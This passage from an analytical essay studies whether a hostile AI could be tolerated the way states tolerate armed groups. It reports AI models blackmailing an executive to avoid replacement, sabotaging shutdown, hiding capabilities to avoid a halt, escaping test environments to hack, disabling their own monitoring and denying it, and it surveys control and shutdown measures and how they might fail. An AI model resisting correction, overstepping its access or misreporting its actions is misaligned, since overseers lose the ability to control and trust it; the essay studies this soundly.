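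Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that θ will rise and γ will fall as AI improves. New kinds of work could keep AIs dependent on people for a long time. People could also preserve some ability to do damage, for example by keeping control of power stations, though an AI that already held the grid hostage would have removed much of that ability.

### Halting before power shifts

People might foresee the change and stop it. In another part of the model, they can halt the AI's development after the first period and keep the existing deal. If they don't, the AI becomes more capable and independent, and the two sides bargain again.

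Suppose the current deal gives people 40 and the AI 60, and a more capable AI would create 200 to share. Both would gain from a later deal that gave people 50 and the AI 150. But if people expect the stronger AI to leave them only 20, they will halt its development. Fearon and Powell describe this logic in preventive war. A promise the AI could not break would solve the problem. Mohseni thinks people should build ways to bind an AI while they can still stop it, because later the AI could dictate the terms and might outwit whoever enforced them.

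Halting is not necessarily less likely when an AI cares somewhat about people. In one example, Mohseni made the AI 50 times as capable in the second period and varied its independence and bargaining power. When the AI cared nothing for people, they halted in 65% of cases even though a better deal for both sides existed. This rose to 86% when the AI put a weight of 0.8 out of 1 on their welfare. A caring AI gave people a better deal in the first period, so they had more to lose by letting it change. These wasteful halts disappeared only when the weight was almost 1.

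The threat of a halt gives a capable AI a reason to hide its abilities. If hiding them successfully is worth 100 to the AI and tests catch 30% of attempts, the AI gains on average as long as the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 70. If tests catch 95%, the drawbacks must amount to less than 5. In Mohseni's model, an AI that shares people's goals may also hide its abilities, so discovering hidden abilities would not prove that an AI was hostile.

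Mohseni also assumes that a halt always works and that the AI cannot retaliate. These assumptions fit a laboratory that decides not to train a more powerful system, but they fit much less well once an AI controls a power grid, because trying to limit its growth could set off the damage people hoped to avoid.

If people wait too long, the AI becomes the stronger side and decides whether to tolerate them. A dominant AI would have reason to take away people's ability to shut it down, even if it let them live comfortably, just as the government in Powell's later model disarms its opponents whenever it can.

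### Whether an AI that doesn't need people would harm them

Barnett is more optimistic about this reversal. In his replies to critics, he argues that as people lose influence, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to. He compares people in that future to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, others would have much more reason to fight them.

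The comparison also gives cause for concern, because many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers who did not need their labour and often had no particular wish to harm them. Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests. He answers that people, unlike animals, can make agreements and might enhance their own abilities. AIs might also adopt norms against harming weaker beings, since each could one day face a stronger AI. But the stronger side needs a reason to keep an agreement, and an AI would gain from such a norm only if it expected later AIs to follow it.

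Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI could make people poorer without attacking, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. His example is horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Barnett thinks people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, because the economy would be much larger. In Mohseni's model, a larger economy does not guarantee this, because the weaker side can count only on what it could get without a deal.

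The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI's goals have a limit. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of something might have little use for the resources people live on, and Mohseni concedes that it could satisfy people who cared only about consumption using few resources. But he replies to Barnett that people may also want the power to correct the AI, and that this power would threaten even a modest goal.

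He calculates how much an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would have to care about people to leave them that power. The weight it puts on their welfare must be at least ρg/(ρg + c), where ρ is the chance that people would use their control to correct the AI, g is how well its own goal is being met on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is how much people value control. If ρ is 0.5, g is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the AI must give people's welfare half the weight in its decisions. If people were certain to correct it, the required weight would rise to two-thirds. Better oversight therefore gives an AI more reason to resist oversight, unless it already cares a good deal about people.

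## Evidence on whether an AI shares the features that kept armed groups tolerated

Goldstein's and Mohseni's arguments depend on assumptions about what a hostile AI would be like, and researchers can now check some of them. An AI would be easier to tolerate if it shared the features that helped armed groups survive alongside governments, such as leaders who could keep a promise or dependence on the local economy. The evidence comes from tests in which AI models faced replacement, incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, and studies of how a government could remove an AI from computer networks.

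### Blackmail by models facing replacement

*Agentic misalignment* describes experiments that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran in 2025 to test whether AI models would use threats to avoid being replaced. Each model managed email for a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, it was instructed to serve American interests. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and would replace the model that day with a system that had the opposite goal. Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times with each of 16 models and counted how often each one tried to blackmail Kyle.

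| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% (12% after a small change to the prompt) |

Twelve of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle in more than half of their runs. Some models also misbehaved when they faced replacement by a better system with the same goals, or when their goals conflicted with the company's but nobody planned to replace them. No model misbehaved when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals.

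The setting was very artificial. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic wrote them this way to make blackmail look like the only option, and noted that models generally preferred ethical methods when these were available. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI at a real company would make threats, but they do show that models could find leverage and use it without anyone suggesting it. The experiment stopped at the threat, so it did not test whether a model would have kept the secret if Kyle had given in.

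Models can also resist shutdown without threatening anyone. In another 2025 test, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in seven of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

Newer models blackmail less often in the original tests, but the results are harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it did not report full results because the model often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison 2025). In the earlier experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. A low blackmail rate might therefore mean that a model has become safer, or only that it recognises a well-known test.

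In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. It also described newer failures in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. These failures may matter more for a pact than blackmail does, because people could hardly rely on an AI's restraint if it falsified the records they used to check it.

### Incidents disclosed by October 2026

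In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real case of this kind of misbehaviour. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a technology company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Several agents worked together on the attack, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) reports that they spent four days unchecked on the internet. Lieu had just introduced a bill on AI kill switches, so he had reason to stress the danger.

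OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) records unauthorised hacking by systems from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model paid for something it needed with someone else's cryptocurrency. In both cases, the model's written reasoning raised the question of whether the action was ethical, and the model went ahead.

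*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes no case in which an agent demanded to be left running. The agents mostly broke rules to finish tasks people had given them. The article also reports that an earlier disclosure included an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". That is closer to such a demand, but removing a limit is different from threatening someone who tries to restore it.

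This is moderately good evidence that agents were not making such demands. Developers can miss quiet misbehaviour for months, but a demand only works if it reaches a person. The main doubt is whether a company would publish a demand it received. The agents also had little to threaten anyone with, so their record is weaker evidence of what an AI in control of a power grid would do.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures the real issues. The objection also matters for bargaining, because an agent that breaks into a website to finish its assigned task may have no lasting aim of its own that people could satisfy in return for restraint. Better training and tighter access controls would be more useful with these agents than offering them a deal.

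### What it would take to remove an AI from networks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of their information, but none did.

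METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. These agents appeared far from able to survive a high-priority effort to shut them down. Governments tolerated armed groups because removing them was impossible or too destructive, and this condition therefore did not hold for the AI systems of early 2026.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered a much harder case. He assumed an AI that had spread around the world, could survive without human maintenance and threatened people on a large scale. He looked for methods that the United States could use alone and at short notice.

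| Option | Why it might fail | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings shield computers, and the AI might restore itself from backups | Loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Traffic has many alternative routes, and the AI would survive on machines it already held | Disruption of finance, industry, traffic control and public safety |
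| Self-copying programs that use up the AI's computing power | The AI might adapt faster than the programs | Programs that people may be unable to remove afterwards |
| A "hunter/killer" AI that deletes the hostile one | It might need as much independence as its target | A second AI outside human control |

The pulse would need many weapons. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, nobody could know beforehand how many computers would stop working. If the AI survived, people would have wrecked the power and communications they needed to fight it.

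An internet shutdown would be less destructive but would only contain the AI. The most practical method Vermeer found is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most address lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. During the shutdown, people would have to organise the AI's removal without the internet.

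Vermeer concluded that none of these options was likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and planning their response with other countries in advance. If his assumptions held, people would be in the position of a state that tolerates a growing group because war would be too destructive. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he said would probably be better wherever people could identify the targets. His paper is therefore only weak evidence that people could not remove an AI at an earlier stage.

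Companies are preparing for that stage. Axios reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point, and that OpenAI wants shutdown procedures that don't wait for a person. OpenAI also wrote, in an incident report that Forlini quotes, that it had blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. Such measures work best while an AI still runs on its developer's machines.

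### The eight features compared

| Feature that supported toleration | Would an AI have it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Home territory | Absent | AI systems run in buildings that other people own |
| Constituency | Unknown | No AI has yet asked the public to take its side |
| Leaders the state can punish | Unknown | Models act to avoid replacement, but sometimes with threats |
| Control over members, or copies | Unknown | Agents have cooperated, but runs of one model often differ |
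| Restraint that outsiders can observe | Present for open attacks, absent for secret preparations | Developers found several incidents months late |
| Slow growth | Absent | METR expected a large change within months |
| Reliance on the host economy | Present | AI needs chips, electricity and repairs |
| Outside patron | Unknown | No known case, but a government could shelter an AI |

The Wa army has hills that are hard for soldiers to enter. An AI in a data centre would lack that protection, because police can walk in and a power company can disconnect the building. An AI with copies on thousands of ordinary computers would be harder to find, but it would be hiding more than holding territory, since it would depend on the computers' owners not noticing it or not being able to remove it.

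Hezbollah's following among Lebanese Shia made soldiers reluctant to fight it. If an AI held a power grid hostage, people who depended on the grid might want the government to give in without supporting the AI. People who relied on the AI for work or companionship might oppose shutting it down, but nobody knows how many still would after it made threats. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced his bill with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, which suggests that control over AI has some support in both American parties.

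A government can jail or kill a commander, and other commanders may behave better as a result. Deleting one copy of an AI leaves the others with the same abilities, and it is unclear whether they would see the loss as a punishment. In Anthropic's experiments, the prospect of replacement led models to blackmail instead of obedience. Conditional repression would also be hard to apply if people could not tell which copies had broken a pact.

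The same experiments give reason to doubt that one copy of an AI could make promises for the rest. Claude Opus 3 blackmailed Kyle in 51 of 100 runs of the same scenario. Suppose an AI has 10,000 copies, and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping a pact for a year. If they act independently, about ten will break it, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000. MS-13's leaders could punish members who killed without permission, and an AI might find a way to police its copies too. Copies with the same goals might also be less likely to split into factions than the Tamil Tigers were. But a shared flaw could make them all break the pact together.

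Later versions of an AI may have different goals from the version that agreed to a pact. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay, argues that an early misaligned AI might decide that designing a successor was too risky, because the successor might not share its goals. That would slow the AI's growth and make a pact more stable. If it did build a successor, people could be no surer that the successor would honour the pact than the Putumayo fighters could be about Colombia's next president.

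People could easily check an AI's promise not to turn off the power, because everyone would notice if it did. Checking whether it was copying itself or looking for weaknesses in other networks would be much harder. OpenAI added four cases in mid-October, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September. METR thought routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases on its list, since no agent had effectively disabled monitors or erased the logs. But OpenAI later disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Outsiders would have even less evidence if an AI ran on machines it had taken over, where it could control the logs.

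Hezbollah took 17 years to build its rocket arsenal. An AI can copy itself as soon as it has another computer to run on, but it cannot manufacture advanced chips by itself. Vermeer points out that an escaped AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while a defensive AI could use whole data centres. This disadvantage in computing power may be the strongest reason to think people could contain an early AI more easily than a militia.

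An AI's reliance on electricity also weakens its threat to destroy a power grid, because its own computers might stop when the grid did. The threat would be more believable from an AI that had protected backup power, or that cared more about some other goal than about continuing to run. A threat to destroy a payment network would also be more believable, since the AI would still have electricity for a while afterward.

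A foreign government could give an AI chips, power and a place to run, much as China supplies the Wa army. It could also protect an AI by refusing to help remove it. Vermeer notes that most of the largest internet providers are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not easily shut down the internet alone. Governments might also blame each other for what an AI had done. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a global cyberattack by AI agents, in which participants playing senior US officials needed above all to establish who was responsible. They did not learn that the attackers were AI agents until about a week into the game, and they still did not know the agents' motives. A government in that position would not know what to offer in return for restraint, or whether any one agent could accept a deal on behalf of the others.

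Fast growth would also limit how long a pact could last. If people had a 90% chance of removing an AI today, and that chance fell by ten percentage points each month, it would be 50% after four months. Even a one-year pact would last longer than the balance of power it was based on. While the chance of removal was still 90%, people would have little reason to make a pact unless a fight would cause extreme damage.
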